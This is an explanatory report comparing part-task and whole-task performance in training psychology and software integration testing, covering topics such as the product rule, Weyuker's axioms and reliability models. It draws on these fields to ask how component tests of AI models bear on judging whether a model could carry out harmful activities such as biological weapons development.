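# Part-task and whole-task performance in human skill research and systems integration testing, and what they imply for judging harmful AI capability

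## What part tests and end-to-end tests measure

Training psychologists and systems engineers have long studied how performance on the parts of a job relates to performance on the whole job. A trainee pilot who has mastered each manoeuvre may still be unable to fly the mission, and components that work on the bench may fail once connected. People who assess AI models for dangerous abilities now face a similar problem, because they mostly test separate steps of a harmful activity but must judge whether a model could carry out the whole activity or help someone else do it.

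In December 1928 the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield operated on his sister for a brain tumour and removed much of her right frontal lobe. *Against the Current* (Leblanc, 2019) reports that she left hospital with no neurological deficits, and Penfield at first saw no mental symptoms either. About a year later she set out to make a simple supper for one guest and four of her family. *Cooking breakfast after a brain injury* (Tanguay, Davidson and colleagues, 2014) quotes Penfield's account of what happened. When supper was due, all the food was there and one or two things were on the stove, but the salad was not ready, she had not started the meat, and she was distressed and confused after hours of working alone. Penfield came to describe her trouble as "a lack of capacity for planned administration."

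As evidence this is thin. Nobody tested her on the salad and the meat separately, and the tumour was growing back. Shallice and Burgess (1991), in *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man*, had better controls. Their three patients with frontal injuries scored well on tests of perception, language and intelligence, yet had severe difficulty when they had to get through a number of fairly simple tasks in 15 to 30 minutes. Typically they spent too long on one of them. Shallice and Burgess ruled out poor memory and poor motivation, and argued that the patients could not revive an earlier intention when nothing in front of them signalled it. Even so, these were tests of general abilities and not of the tasks' own pieces. The ten patients in *Cognitive structure of executive deficits in patients with frontal lesions* (2005) come closer to the point. They did as well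 as healthy people at generating the script of an activity, and then showed marked anomalies when they had to plan and prepare a real meal. (They also did badly on many pencil-and-paper tests, so they were not people with every part intact.)

### Parts, wholes and the tests of each

A *whole task* is the complete activity that someone wants done or wants to prevent. Here it is serving supper at the hour the guest expects it. A *part task* is a piece of the whole that someone can practise or test separately, such as making the salad. A *part test*, which AI assessors also call a component test, covers one part task, and the tester supplies the inputs, such as washed lettuce. In an *end-to-end test*, the person, system or model does the whole task and has to work with the results of its own earlier steps, so a cook who forgot to buy lettuce has none for the salad.

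Medical schools use both kinds of test in the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), where students perform clinical tasks at a series of stations. *Influences of OSCE design on students' diagnostic reasoning* gives an example of each. At a whole-task station, the student examines a patient based on the patient's complaint and has to find the diagnosis. At a part-task station, the examiner names a disease and the student demonstrates the physical examination for it. The student may make much the same movements at both stations, but only the whole-task station requires the student to decide which examination to do.

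That omission is easy to miss because the tester decides when the step is needed without noticing. *Transfer*, a National Academies review chapter on training, cites an argument by the psychologists Charney and Reder that if training always makes it obvious which procedure to use, the trainee never practises recognising when to use it. A part test likewise doesn't measure that recognition, because the tester supplies the information that it is time for the step.

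Software engineers call a test of one piece of code alone a *unit test*. Pretschner and Gregor (2023), in *Understanding Integration Testing*, explain that the tester usually has to replace the neighbouring pieces with stand-ins (stubs or mocks) that return prepared answers. An *integration test* checks several real pieces working together. Engineers sometimes call a test of the complete system an end-to-end test, as this report does.

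Two components can each be correct and still fail to work together. In Pretschner and Gregor's example, the written specifications for two components leave open the message format. One programmer picks XML and the other picks JSON, which is incompatible with it. Each component meets its own specification and passes its own unit tests, but the two cannot communicate. This is an *interface fault*, a defect in how two parts fit together. Mismatched units of measurement, timing or assumptions cause the same kind of problem. Pretschner and Gregor point out that no single component is to blame in such a case. They add that the integration tests are usually the only specification for the combination, so a tester may have no separate document to check it against.

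Testing parts separately cannot reveal some properties of the whole system. For example, many adaptive cruise controls amplify small changes in speed from one car to the next until a traffic jam forms with no visible cause. No test of one car on an empty track can show this amplification.

### Why assessors of AI test the parts

Most harmful activities can't be tested end to end, because doing so might mean committing the crime or making the weapon. Where the whole task is lawful, it may still take months or need a laboratory and a skilled team. Milder versions of these constraints led other fields to train and test people on parts of tasks long ago. The National Academies' chapter says flight schools can save money by training some components in simulators, and notes that nobody would put a novice straight into a tank crew. At the rehabilitation centre where Tanguay and colleagues recruited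 their patients, staff watched each patient cook four real meals, one a week, before writing a first assessment. The researchers wanted a computer test that could replace some of that work.

Anthropic's *System card* (2025), a report on the abilities and risks of its AI models Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, describes separate tests related to biological weapons: knowledge questions, long virology tasks, attempts to evade the screening of DNA orders, short computational biology tasks, and a planning trial. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven AI companies, describes the planning trial. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte then graded the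 plans against a detailed rubric covering the key steps.

The trial is a part test of planning, though it can look like an end-to-end test because the plan covers the whole activity. Nobody makes anything, and a mistake in an early step lowers the rubric score, whereas in reality it might have ended the attempt. The frontal patients could produce a script but then made mistakes with the meal itself, which is a reason to distinguish planning from doing, at least in people.

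Anthropic was still testing this way in 2026, though the question had become harder. According to *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the company's chemical and biological testing, Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known chemical and biological weapons. It now tests whether a model could replace expert researchers or greatly speed them up. One task, added in May 2026, is to design RNA sequences, which is only a small part of what such experts do.

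### What a pass or a fail seems to show

The *inference from success* is the conclusion that a model can do the whole task because it passes every part test. It is sound only if the list of parts is complete and the model can manage each part when its inputs come from its own earlier output rather than from the tester. When the inference is wrong, the result is a false alarm, and a developer restricts or withholds a model that could not have done the harm.

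The *inference from failure* is the step from "it fails a part test" to "it cannot do the whole task". A model that cannot do a necessary step cannot complete the task alone, which makes this inference look safer, but the failed step may not be necessary. A user may know another route, do the step by hand, or buy its product from a supplier. The testers may also have got less out of the model than a determined user would. If the inference is wrong, the developer is falsely reassured and releases a model that can do the task or help someone do it.

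Unlike assessors of harmful capability, engineers want the whole system to work, so the danger for them is that success on the parts gives false reassurance, as when a team trusts its unit tests and ships a broken product. The finding that sound parts often fail together is therefore bad news for an aircraft manufacturer but, if anything, mildly reassuring to someone worried about weapons. Engineering advice about testing developed to guard against overestimating a system, but an assessor of harmful capability has at least as much reason to worry about underestimating one.

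Developers do not always infer from success on part tests that a model can do the whole task. In 2025 Anthropic concluded only that it could not rule out serious help with biological weapons from Claude Opus 4. It deployed the model under stricter safeguards as a precaution, which did not depend on the model being able to do the whole task. In 2026 Claude Mythos Preview beat top human performance on every task in a suite of AI research tasks, according to *Section 2: RSP Evaluations*, a third-party summary of the system card. Anthropic still judged that the model could not replace research staff, especially senior ones, though it held that view with less confidence than for any earlier model.

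The *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, notes that most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work were already saturated, meaning that models scored at or near the maximum. Assessors can no longer be reassured by a model's failure on a saturated part test, so it becomes more urgent to work out what a pass implies.

### Three questions about parts and wholes

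"Do the parts predict the whole?" combines three questions that can have different answers. Does the whole task succeed as often as the part scores imply? Do people or systems that score higher on the parts also score higher on the whole task? Does practising the parts improve performance on the whole task?

Three trainees might have part scores that predict they will complete the whole task 80, 60 and 40 percent of the time. If they actually complete it 40, 30 and 20 percent of the time, the predicted ranking is correct but the predicted rates are double the real ones. With actual rates of 40, 60 and 80 percent, the average would match the prediction, but the ranking would be reversed.

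Tanguay and colleagues gave 22 people with brain injuries and 22 healthy people a touch-screen task in which they had to cook five foods so that all were ready together, while also setting a table. The patients did far worse as a group, but their individual scores did not correlate with staff ratings of real meals they had cooked. This is weak evidence that no relation exists, because the sample was small, the ratings used a four-point scale, and some of the meals may have been cooked as much as three years earlier. The study does show that a test can separate the injured from the healthy and still predict poorly which patients can safely cook at home. The test simulated the whole task, so one would expect it to predict real cooking better than a test of one part would.

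The question about practice concerns *transfer*, the effect of practice on one task on later performance of another. This question sets a lower standard than the other two. The National Academies' chapter notes that even where whole-task practice is better, part practice may be worth having if it helps to a reasonable degree, because it can be much cheaper. Part practice does not always help. Trainees who learned to recognise correct flight paths became no better at producing them.

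The later evidence divides along these lines. Training experiments answer the question about practice. Prediction studies mostly report correlations, which concern ranking, and a high correlation is compatible with a whole-task success rate of 5 percent or 50 percent. Fault surveys and accident investigations show how a whole can fail when its parts seemed sound, but they rarely yield a rate because they start from failures. Experiments that run the same AI system on the parts and on the whole, and count successes on both, answer the question about rates most directly. An assessor can use a ranking to judge whether a new model is more dangerous than the last one, but needs a rate to judge whether it is dangerous at all.

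### The product rule and the composition gap

A prediction for the whole has to come from somewhere, and the usual starting point is the *product rule*: multiply the success rates of the parts. If a task has *n* parts with success rates *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the predicted rate for the whole is

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

With five parts at 90 percent each, this gives 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.59, or 59 percent. The rule assumes that the whole succeeds only if every part does, that the parts succeed independently of one another, and that each behaves in the whole as it did alone. The prediction falls quickly as parts are added, unless each part is very reliable:

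| Success rate of each part | 5 parts | 10 parts | 20 parts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

The *composition gap* is the observed success rate on the whole task minus the rate predicted from its parts. If the predicted rate is 59 percent and the five-part task succeeds 40 percent of the time, the gap is minus 19 percentage points; if it succeeds 75 percent of the time, the gap is plus 16. The drop from 90 to 59 percent is not a composition gap, because multiplying the five parts' success rates would produce it even if the parts fitted together perfectly.

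A negative gap can come from an interface fault or from a step that the assessor left off the list, since the rule in effect scores a missing step at 100 percent. It can also arise because performance on one part changes when it is combined with others. Tanguay and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people with Parkinson's disease took the same breakfast test and cooked about as well as healthy people of their age, but largely neglected to set the table. The researchers suspected that the patients had neglected the table to keep up their cooking. Gaps can also be positive, for instance when a later step exposes an earlier mistake in time to fix it, or when the parts tend to succeed on the same occasions.

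Small samples can also produce an apparent gap where none exists. If each 90 percent score in the example comes from 20 attempts, the predicted 59 percent has a standard error of about ten points, before counting uncertainty in the end-to-end result. An observed end-to-end rate of 50 percent would then be no evidence of a gap.

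## Theory: when the parts determine the whole

The product rule predicts a single result for the whole from the part scores, but the same scores are compatible with many other results. Software engineers have explained why more precisely than researchers in other fields, partly because a program's parts have definite boundaries and a tester can run each part thousands of times. They have proved that thorough tests of the parts can leave the whole badly tested, and they have worked out what else a tester would have to measure to calculate the result for the whole from its parts.

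### Weyuker's two properties

Testers can't try a program on every possible input, so they need a rule for deciding when they have tested enough. In *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, Zhu, Hall and May call such a rule an adequacy criterion. A simple one, statement coverage, requires the test inputs to make the program execute every statement at least once. Path coverage requires them to take the program along every route from start to end. A set of tests that meets a criterion is thorough by that standard, but a program that passes the tests can still contain errors.

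In 1986 the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker proposed a list of properties that any sensible criterion should have, and two of them concern parts and wholes. *Antidecomposition* means that thorough testing of a program need not amount to thorough testing of a component inside it. *Anticomposition* means that thorough testing of two components need not amount to thorough testing of the two joined together. Rosenblum (1997), in *Adequate Testing of Component-Based Software*, quotes the exact versions, which come to this:

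- Antidecomposition: there is a program *P* with a component *Q*, and a set of test inputs *T*, such that *T* is adequate for *P* but *T*′ is inadequate for *Q*. Here *T*′ is the set of values that the variables can have on entering *Q* when *P* runs on the inputs in *T*.
- Anticomposition: there are programs *P* and *Q*, and a set of test inputs *T*, such that *T* is adequate for *P*, and the values that *P* hands on when it runs on *T* are adequate for *Q*, yet *T* is inadequate for the program that runs *P* and then *Q*.

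A four-line program is enough to illustrate antidecomposition. Its third line is the component *Q*, which makes a negative number positive:

```
read x
x = x * x
if x < 0 then x = -x
print x
```

A square is never negative, so the statement `x = -x` can never run within this program. The single input 3 executes every reachable statement, which is enough for statement coverage because it counts only those. But this input passes only the number 9 to *Q*, and testing *Q* alone would also require a negative number. If the programmer had mistyped the statement as `x = x`, the program would still work on every input, and the mistake would show only when someone reused *Q* elsewhere.

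For anticomposition, take two components of a shop's billing program:

```
P:  if the order is a gift then payers = 0, else payers = 1
Q:  if the customer wants a split bill then share = total / payers, else share = total
```

Each component has two paths. A tester tries a gift without a split bill, then an ordinary order with a split bill, and both work. These two orders cover both paths through *P*, and the values *P* passes to *Q* cover both paths through *Q*. But the joined program has four paths, and one of the two untested ones, a gift with a split bill, makes it divide by zero. With ten two-path components in a row, there would be 1,024 combinations, and two well-chosen tests could still cover both paths through every component.

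Statement coverage would not have alerted the tester, because the two orders satisfied it. Any tests that run every statement of *P* and every statement of *Q* also run every statement of the two joined together. By Weyuker's list, this is a weakness of statement coverage, which does not account for how the parts interact.

### The dispute about the axioms

Weyuker called the properties axioms. Zweben and Gourlay criticized them in 1989, as did the computer scientist Dick Hamlet. According to Zhu and colleagues, the critics objected that most criteria came out alike when judged against the axioms, so the axioms were little help in choosing between criteria.

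A criterion for adequate testing can have both the antidecomposition and the anticomposition property without having anything to do with what the program does. One deliberately absurd criterion gives every program a code number from which its text could be reconstructed, and calls a set of tests adequate if it contains the program's own number.

Weyuker had seen that the list was too permissive, and in 1988, before the attack, she added three properties to exclude unsuitable criteria. The first was that renaming a program's variables must not change which tests are adequate for it. The absurd criterion violates this property because renaming the variables changes the program's code number. The second was that adequate tests must execute every reachable statement. The third was that for every number *n*, some program needs exactly *n* tests.

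These additions answer the absurd example better than they answer the objection, which was about telling serious criteria apart. The axioms did prove somewhat useful for that. One axiom requires every program to have an adequate set of tests. Weyuker's own criteria, proposed with Rapps in 1985, failed this condition, and Frankl and Weyuker redefined them. Zhu later combined some of the axioms with other researchers' conditions and separated criteria that differed only subtly. Zweben, one of the critics, thought the axioms worth repairing and went on to formalise them with Parrish.

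The two properties about parts and wholes still hold. Rosenblum calls them "undeniably true" but says they are of limited use. They cover only components that run one after another, whereas modern components call each other in more complicated ways. They assume complete adequacy, which testers rarely reach. And they begin with "there is", so they describe the worst case. They show that thorough part tests can miss a fault in the whole, but not how often that happens.

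Rosenblum's remedy was to judge a component's tests by the program that will use it. An input is relevant if that program can send it to the component. In the squaring program, *Q* receives only squares. Running *Q* on −3 alone covers every statement in it, which is adequate by the ordinary standard, but tests no relevant input. Running it on 9 tests *Q* adequately for this program, though not in general.

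An assessor who gives an AI model a tidy, correct input for the fourth step of a task may be in the same position as the tester who tried −3, if the model's first three steps would never produce such an input. Rosenblum also points out that a component's developer can't foresee every program that will use it, and that each new use may call for new tests. The developer of a general-purpose AI model has the same difficulty before release.

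### What dependence between parts can explain

Suppose an assessor knows how often each part succeeds within the whole task, but not which successes occur together. In 100 runs of a five-part task, each part succeeds 90 times. In how many runs do all five parts succeed?

All the parts can succeed together in at most 90 runs, because the first part succeeds in only 90. They succeed together in exactly 90 if they all fail in the same ten runs.

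For the lower limit, count the failures. Five parts with ten failures each have 50 failures between them. These do the most damage if no two fall in the same run, and then they spoil 50 runs and leave 50 successes. For any success rates *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the same reasoning gives

1 − [(1 − *p*₁) + … + (1 − *p*ₙ)] ≤ *P* ≤ the smallest of *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ

with zero as the lower limit if the left-hand side is negative. The product rule's answer always lies between the two limits:

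| Parts | Lowest possible | If independent | Highest possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 at 90% | 50% | 59% | 90% |
| 10 at 90% | 0% | 35% | 90% |
| 5 at 99% | 95% | 95% | 99% |
| 20 at 99% | 80% | 82% | 99% |

In three of these four rows, the product is much nearer the bottom of the range than the top. With five parts at 90 percent, dependence between the parts can lower the result by up to 9 points or raise it by up to 31. If the parts behave in the whole as they did alone, an assessor who multiplies their scores gets a figure close to the lowest those scores allow, and so risks underestimating a dangerous ability.

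Successes often cluster because some runs are easier than others. Suppose a task has five parts, and half the runs are easy. Every part succeeds in the easy runs, and in the hard runs each part succeeds 80 percent of the time, independently of the others. Each part's overall score is still 90 percent. The whole task succeeds in all the easy runs and in 0.8⁵, or 33 percent, of the hard ones. Its overall success rate is therefore 66 percent, compared with the 59 percent given by the product rule.

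These limits help explain the composition gaps in the earlier examples, where five parts that each succeeded 90 percent of the time made a whole that succeeded either 75 or 40 percent of the time. Dependence between the parts could by itself explain the 75 percent, but not the 40 percent. In 100 runs, the parts' separate scores imply only 50 part failures, too few to cause 60 failed runs. Unless the difference is due to chance, some part must fail more often inside the whole than it did alone, or the whole must contain an untested step. A result between 50 and 59 percent could come from dependence or from either of these causes. If the whole succeeds more than 90 percent of the time, some part must be doing better in the whole than alone, or the whole must sometimes succeed without it.

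### Cheung's model: how often each part runs

A range from 50 to 90 percent is too wide for most decisions. To narrow it, the tester needs to know how the whole uses its parts. *A User-Oriented Software Reliability Model* (Cheung, 1980) begins with the observation that a program with known errors can still serve people reliably, as long as their requests don't involve the defective parts.

Cheung, of Bell Laboratories, treated a running program as a series of moves from one component to another. Each component has a reliability, its chance of working correctly each time it runs. Each possible move has a probability, which the engineer measures by recording the program in use. This is a Markov model, meaning that the probability of the next move depends only on which component is running now, not on how the program got there. A run succeeds if it reaches the end without any component failing.

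Suppose component A runs once and works 99 percent of the time, while component B works 95 percent of the time. If B also runs once, the program succeeds 0.99 × 0.95 = 94 percent of the time. If B runs ten times, the program succeeds only 0.99 × 0.95¹⁰ = 59 percent of the time, even though neither component has become less reliable.

Even the average number of runs isn't quite enough. Suppose that after each run of B the program ends with probability 0.1 and otherwise goes back to B, so that B would run ten times on average if it never failed. Let *x* be the chance that everything goes right from the moment B is about to start. B has to work, and then either the program ends or it faces the same chance again:

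*x* = 0.95 × (0.1 + 0.9*x*)

This gives *x* = 0.655, and multiplying by A's 0.99 gives 65 percent. That is better than 59 percent because the short runs gain more than the long ones lose.

The model also shows which parts matter most. In the version with exactly ten runs of B, making A perfect would raise the result from 59 to 60 percent, while improving B from 95 to 99 percent would raise it to 90 percent. A table of part scores with one entry each for A and B would not show this difference.

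Cheung's observation about defective parts also weakens the inference that if a part fails, the whole will fail. If a component works only 10 percent of the time but is used in only a fifth of runs, an otherwise perfect program still succeeds 82 percent of the time. Cheung could measure users' habits and treat them as fixed, but a person planning harm may change route to avoid a step that the model does badly. In that case, testers who rely on their assumed pattern of use will underestimate the danger.

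The calculation treats B's ten runs as independent chances to fail, but many software faults occur every time on certain inputs and never on others. If all ten runs receive the same input, B either works ten times or fails ten times, and the program's success rate can be nearly as high as if B had run once. Mason, in *Probabilistic Program Analysis for Software Component Reliability*, argues more generally that the usual ways of combining software reliabilities are inadequate because the models differ from the actual systems.

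### Hamlet's theory: what each part receives

Hamlet returned to the problem twenty years after Cheung, in *Theory of System Reliability Based on Components*, written with Mason and Woit. They wanted software components to come with data sheets like those for mechanical parts. A manufacturer can state a mechanical part's reliability once, and the figure holds as long as the customer stays within the part's tolerances. But a software component's reliability depends on its inputs. The developer has to test it on some mixture of inputs, and it will get a different mixture once it is inside a system.

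Their solution was to leave the mixture blank. The developer divides the possible inputs into ranges and measures the failure rate within each, *f*₁ to *f*ₙ. The system's designer later fills in the share of inputs that will fall in each range, *h*₁ to *h*ₙ, and calculates the component's reliability as

*R* = *h*₁(1 − *f*₁) + … + *h*ₙ(1 − *f*ₙ)

To find those shares for a component in the middle of a system, the designer runs a sample of inputs through the component before it and counts where the outputs fall.

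In Hamlet and colleagues' example, component A takes a whole number between about −65,000 and 65,000, finds its distance from 13, and passes the square root of that distance to component B. The table lists B's failure rates alongside two mixtures of inputs. The "drawn evenly" column, which is not part of their example, shows the mixture B would receive if a tester picked its inputs at random from the whole range.

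| Input to B | B's failure rate | Share if drawn evenly | Share when A supplies them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 or less | 10% | 50% | 0% |
| 1 to 10 | 0% | almost none | 10% |
| 11 to 100 | 0% | almost none | 14% |
| over 100 | 2% | 50% | 76% |

On evenly drawn inputs, B works 94 percent of the time. Behind A it works 98.5 percent of the time, because A almost never sends it the numbers that it handles worst. A itself fails on 1 percent of negative inputs and 0.1 percent of positive ones, and with the designer's assumed mixture the two together succeed 98 percent of the time. (The published total is 88 percent. Hamlet and colleagues give A's failure rate on the input zero as 0 and then enter it in the sum as 1. One input out of some 131,000 makes that much difference because a tenth of the assumed use falls on it.)

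Here B did better in the system than its separate test suggested. It could as easily have done worse. If B failed on one input in a thousand and the component before it sent only that input, B would score 99.9 percent alone but fail every time in the system. Hamlet and colleagues note that there is no limit to how much a connection can magnify a component's failures in this way.

Each input range must be narrow enough that the component behaves much the same throughout it. *Component-Based Software Development* considers the extreme case of a single range covering every input. The calculation then combines one number per component, and those numbers do not represent the components. An AI assessor who averages easy and hard items into one score per part test has the same problem.

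### When part results are enough

Taken together, these models imply that a tester can calculate the whole from its parts under four conditions.

1. The tester's inputs resemble those that the part will meet in the whole, both in kind and in proportion. Failing that, the tester has separate results for each kind of input and knows what the proportions will be.
2. The tester knows the pattern of use: which parts run, in what order and how many times. This includes the work of connecting them, which Hamlet and colleagues call glue logic and treat as a set of extra components with failure rates of their own.
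3. The parts share no state. In other words, nothing passes between them except the inputs and outputs that the tester has accounted for. Two components that draw on the same limited memory break this condition, and so do two dishes that compete for one cook's attention.
4. The tester knows how the parts' successes and failures go together. Independence is the simplest case, but any known pattern will do.

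People most often take the last condition for granted when they have a backup. If two programs do the same job and each fails 10 percent of the time, independence implies that both fail only 1 percent of the time. If they fail on the same inputs, both fail 10 percent of the time and the backup adds nothing. Hamlet and colleagues cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson (1986) in which redundant versions of a program shared failures, making the combination less reliable than the product rule implied. Clustered failures raise the overall success rate when every part has to succeed, but lower it when one success is enough. A would-be attacker with two ways past a step needs only one to work, so an assessor who ignores clustering will overestimate the attacker's chances.

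Errors that pass from one part to the next make the conditions harder to meet. If A gives wrong answers, some of B's inputs are wrong too, and a designer who works out B's inputs from A's behaviour will get a false picture of what B should be receiving. Hamlet and colleagues had found ways to estimate B's inputs so that any error would be on the safe side, though they thought the problem needed more work. For them, the safe error was to underestimate reliability, but the same error would lead an assessor of harmful capability to underestimate that capability.

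### How well the predictions have done

Hamlet and colleagues proposed a direct check in which an experimenter splits an existing program into components, measures each one separately and calculates how reliable the whole should be. The experimenter then tests the whole program on random inputs and compares the result with the prediction. The experimenter can repeat this with other mixtures of inputs or finer divisions into components, and can record the inputs each component actually receives to find where a prediction went wrong. The researchers expected the early predictions to be wrong and preferred small textbook programs, because the cause of an error would be easier to find.

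Hamlet and colleagues report little experimental support for the theory. They cite a preliminary trial by Mason and Woit with grep, a Unix program that searches text. They describe the results as promising and say that the trial improved their understanding of glue logic, but they give no predicted figure to compare with a measured one. They also say that the theory still needs testing on larger systems. The mathematics shows that part results can be enough when the conditions hold, but the trial is weak evidence about how often they hold, or nearly hold, in real programs.

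The calculation may not save much work either. The designer has to run A on a sample of realistic inputs to find out what B will receive, then run B on A's outputs to get the next component's inputs, and so on to the end. Hamlet and colleagues acknowledge that a tool for this would do almost all the work of a small random test of the complete system, leaving out only the glue logic. They suggest it might be worth running the glue logic too and checking the final answers, which would turn the calculation into an end-to-end test.

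## Training experiments: does practising the parts improve the whole

People improve at what they practise, so psychologists have asked whether practising the parts of a task makes someone better at the whole. The question hardly arises for software, because repeated test runs do not make a component work better.

In the first of these experiments, in 1900, Steffens had people memorise verse either a whole stanza at a time or in eight-line segments, and found that whole stanzas worked better. Teague, Gittelman and Park (1994), in *A Review of the Literature on Part-Task and Whole-Task Training*, recount that many studies followed in Europe and America, some with a single subject who was also the experimenter. Most favoured whole-task practice by small margins. Interest grew again around the Second World War because military jobs had become more complex, practising them whole was expensive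 and could be dangerous, and soldiers had to keep up some skills that they would use only in wartime.

### The standard design

An experimenter divides trainees into two groups and gives them equal practice time. One group practises the whole task and the other practises parts of it. Then both groups do the whole task, and the experimenter compares their scores.

Two US Air Force researchers, Goettl and Shute, tested part-task training on 80 people who had never used their desktop flight simulator (*Analysis of Part-Task Training Using the Backward-Transfer Technique*, 1996). The whole task was an airborne slalom, in which trainees had three minutes to fly through as many gates as possible. After a short try at the slalom, one group practised it for the rest of the day. The other group spent the day on 19 component tasks, such as levelling a tilted plane, climbing to a given altitude, finding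 a gate on the radar map and flying through a single gate. On the second day everyone flew the slalom.

Goettl and Shute measured transfer with a formula that the psychologist George Katona published in 1940:

transfer = 100 × (*E* − *C*₁) / (*C*₂ − *C*₁)

Here *C*₁ is the whole-task group's score during its initial training, *C*₂ is that group's score at the test, and *E* is the part-task group's score at the test. On the easier courses these were 4.7, 14.1 and 10.1 gates, so transfer was 5.4 / 9.4, or 58 percent. A day on the parts therefore produced a little over half the improvement of a day on the slalom. On the harder courses, transfer was 55 percent. Transfer of 100 percent would mean that the two kinds of practice were equally good, and transfer below zero would mean that part practice had left people worse than beginners.

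Goettl and Shute considered their 55 to 58 percent typical of the field. Part practice was worst for people with poor spatial ability. On the harder courses, those who had practised the parts got through 37 percent of the gates, while those who had practised the slalom itself got through 50 percent. Among people with good spatial ability, the type of practice made no significant difference. Goettl and Shute had expected the reverse, since the usual argument for part practice is that it keeps weaker learners from being overwhelmed.

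### Three ways to divide a task

Results like these depend on what the parts are. In a 1985 review of research on manual control, Wightman and Lintern distinguished three ways of dividing a task into parts. Roessingh, Kappers and Koenderink (2002) illustrate them with everyday examples in *Transfer between training of part-tasks in complex skill training*.

*Segmentation* divides a task into parts done one after another, such as merging onto a motorway and parallel parking in the case of driving. *Fractionation* separates things that people do at the same time, such as steering and checking the mirror. *Simplification* keeps the task whole but makes it easier, for instance by giving a trainee air traffic controller fewer aircraft per hour.

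Segmentation has the best record. Wightman and Sistrunk (1987) taught 40 students to land on an aircraft carrier in a simulator. Some of them started 2,000 feet from touchdown, then moved back to 4,000 feet and then to 6,000, and they landed better than students who had spent an equivalent amount of practice on the full approach. Ash and Holding (1990) had similar success with people with no musical experience who were learning a keyboard piece in three segments of eight notes. However, many trainers who use segments teach the last one first and work backwards, and Wightman and Lintern could not tell from the earlier trials whether the segments or the backward order caused the improvement.

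The evidence on fractionation was less encouraging. Wightman and Lintern concluded that it beat whole-task practice only when the trainer had used a systematic procedure to choose the parts. Simplification usually helped, but less than practising the whole task. Briggs and Naylor (1962), for example, trained male undergraduates to follow a moving target with controls that responded simply. When they moved to more complex controls, the undergraduates carried over some but not all of their skill.

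Trainers also have to decide how to recombine the parts. In what Roessingh and colleagues call pure part training, a trainee practises every part separately before trying the whole. Alternatively, the trainee may combine each new part with the earlier ones. The choice matters because pure part training gives no practice in joining the parts.

### Naylor and Briggs on complexity and organization

Researchers hoped to find a rule for deciding in advance which tasks to divide into parts for practice. Teague and colleagues trace the search to Crafts (1932), who tried to base the rule on features of the tasks. Briggs and Waters (1958) studied one such feature in *Training and Transfer as a Function of Component Interaction*.

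Naylor reviewed three decades of such work in 1962, and the following year he and Briggs built the findings into a theory with two variables. *Task complexity* is how demanding the parts are, and *task organization* is how far the parts depend on one another. Their rule has two halves:

- If organization is high, whole-task practice is better, and its advantage grows as the task becomes more complex.
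- If organization is low, part practice becomes the better choice as the task becomes more complex.

This expectation is understandable, because a complex task leaves a beginner little attention for learning. Dividing the task frees some of that attention, and when the parts are nearly independent, a trainee who has mastered each one has learned almost everything the whole task requires. But a driver who has practised the clutch and the accelerator separately still has to learn how far to press one while releasing the other. The number of such relationships can grow faster than the number of parts. Five interdependent parts form 10 pairs and ten parts form 45, so in a highly organized task, added complexity increases what part practice leaves out.

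The rule became the standard advice, but Stammers pointed out in 1980 that few experiments had tested it and that some of the results contradicted it. In one such experiment, first-grade children learned concepts better with part training even though the task was both difficult and highly organized. In Stammers's own experiment, 72 students tracked a dot on a screen. Early in learning, whole-task practice gained an advantage as complexity increased, which was consistent with the rule, but the advantage disappeared later.

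Stammers blamed the confusion on the two variables, which nobody had defined well enough to measure. Without a measure of organization, a defender of the rule can explain almost any result after the fact by saying that the task was more or less organized than it looked. The idea behind the rule is still plausible and resembles the condition from software theory that the parts must share no state, but the rule is a weak way to predict the result for a new task.

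Teague and colleagues list eight training experiments published between 1968 and 1992. Part training worked better than whole training in seven of them, in tasks that ranged from threading an industrial sewing machine to locating a target aircraft. These results seem to reverse the early findings on poetry, and they suggest that this is because verse was easy to grasp as a whole. Teague and colleagues did not try to pool every available result, so their list is weak evidence of how often part training works better in general.

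### Space Fortress

Several of those experiments used computer games, and one of these, Space Fortress, became the field's shared test. The player uses a joystick to steer a ship around a fortress, which turns to track the ship and fires shells at it. Beginners find the steering hard to learn because the ship keeps drifting in the same direction until the player rotates it and applies thrust. In the version that Roessingh and colleagues used, the player destroys the fortress by hitting it ten times, at least a quarter of a second apart, and then firing two shots in quicker succession. Meanwhile, mines chase the ship, and shots at the fortress have no effect while a mine is on the screen. The player has to recognise one type of mine by a letter memorised beforehand and press a button twice, with the right timing, before shooting it. Missiles are limited, but the player can get more by responding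 when a certain symbol appears twice in a row.

Almost everything in the game happens at once and affects everything else, so by Naylor and Briggs's rule the game should be poorly suited to part training.

In *Adaptive and Part-Whole Training in the Acquisition of a Complex Perceptual-Motor Skill*, Mane, Adams and Donchin (1989) found that players who practised essential subtasks before playing the whole game outperformed all the other groups. They also tested a form of simplification in which the game started slowly and sped up as the player improved. One of the two groups trained this way beat the control group, and the other only matched it. Some of what players learned in the slow game hurt their performance in the fast one, perhaps because the right moment to act had changed.

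According to a later US Army report, the part practice in this study was additional training before whole-task practice began. People who have practised more should play better, whatever they practised. The report also cites an analysis in which training times did not differ significantly, so extra practice may not explain the result. A study designed with equal training hours would still have allowed a cleaner comparison.

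Two other teams developed methods that kept closer to the structure of the game. Frederiksen and White analysed what an expert player has to know and do, and designed a series of exercises that built up to it. Gopher, Weil and Siegel had trainees play the full game throughout, but told them to concentrate first on controlling the ship, then on the mines, then on the bonuses. This method is called *variable-priority training*, or emphasis change. A player concentrating on the mines can avoid being overwhelmed by letting the ship drift a little, and still see how handling the mines affects the rest of the game. The method also makes players try different ways of dividing their attention, which they may never do on their own.

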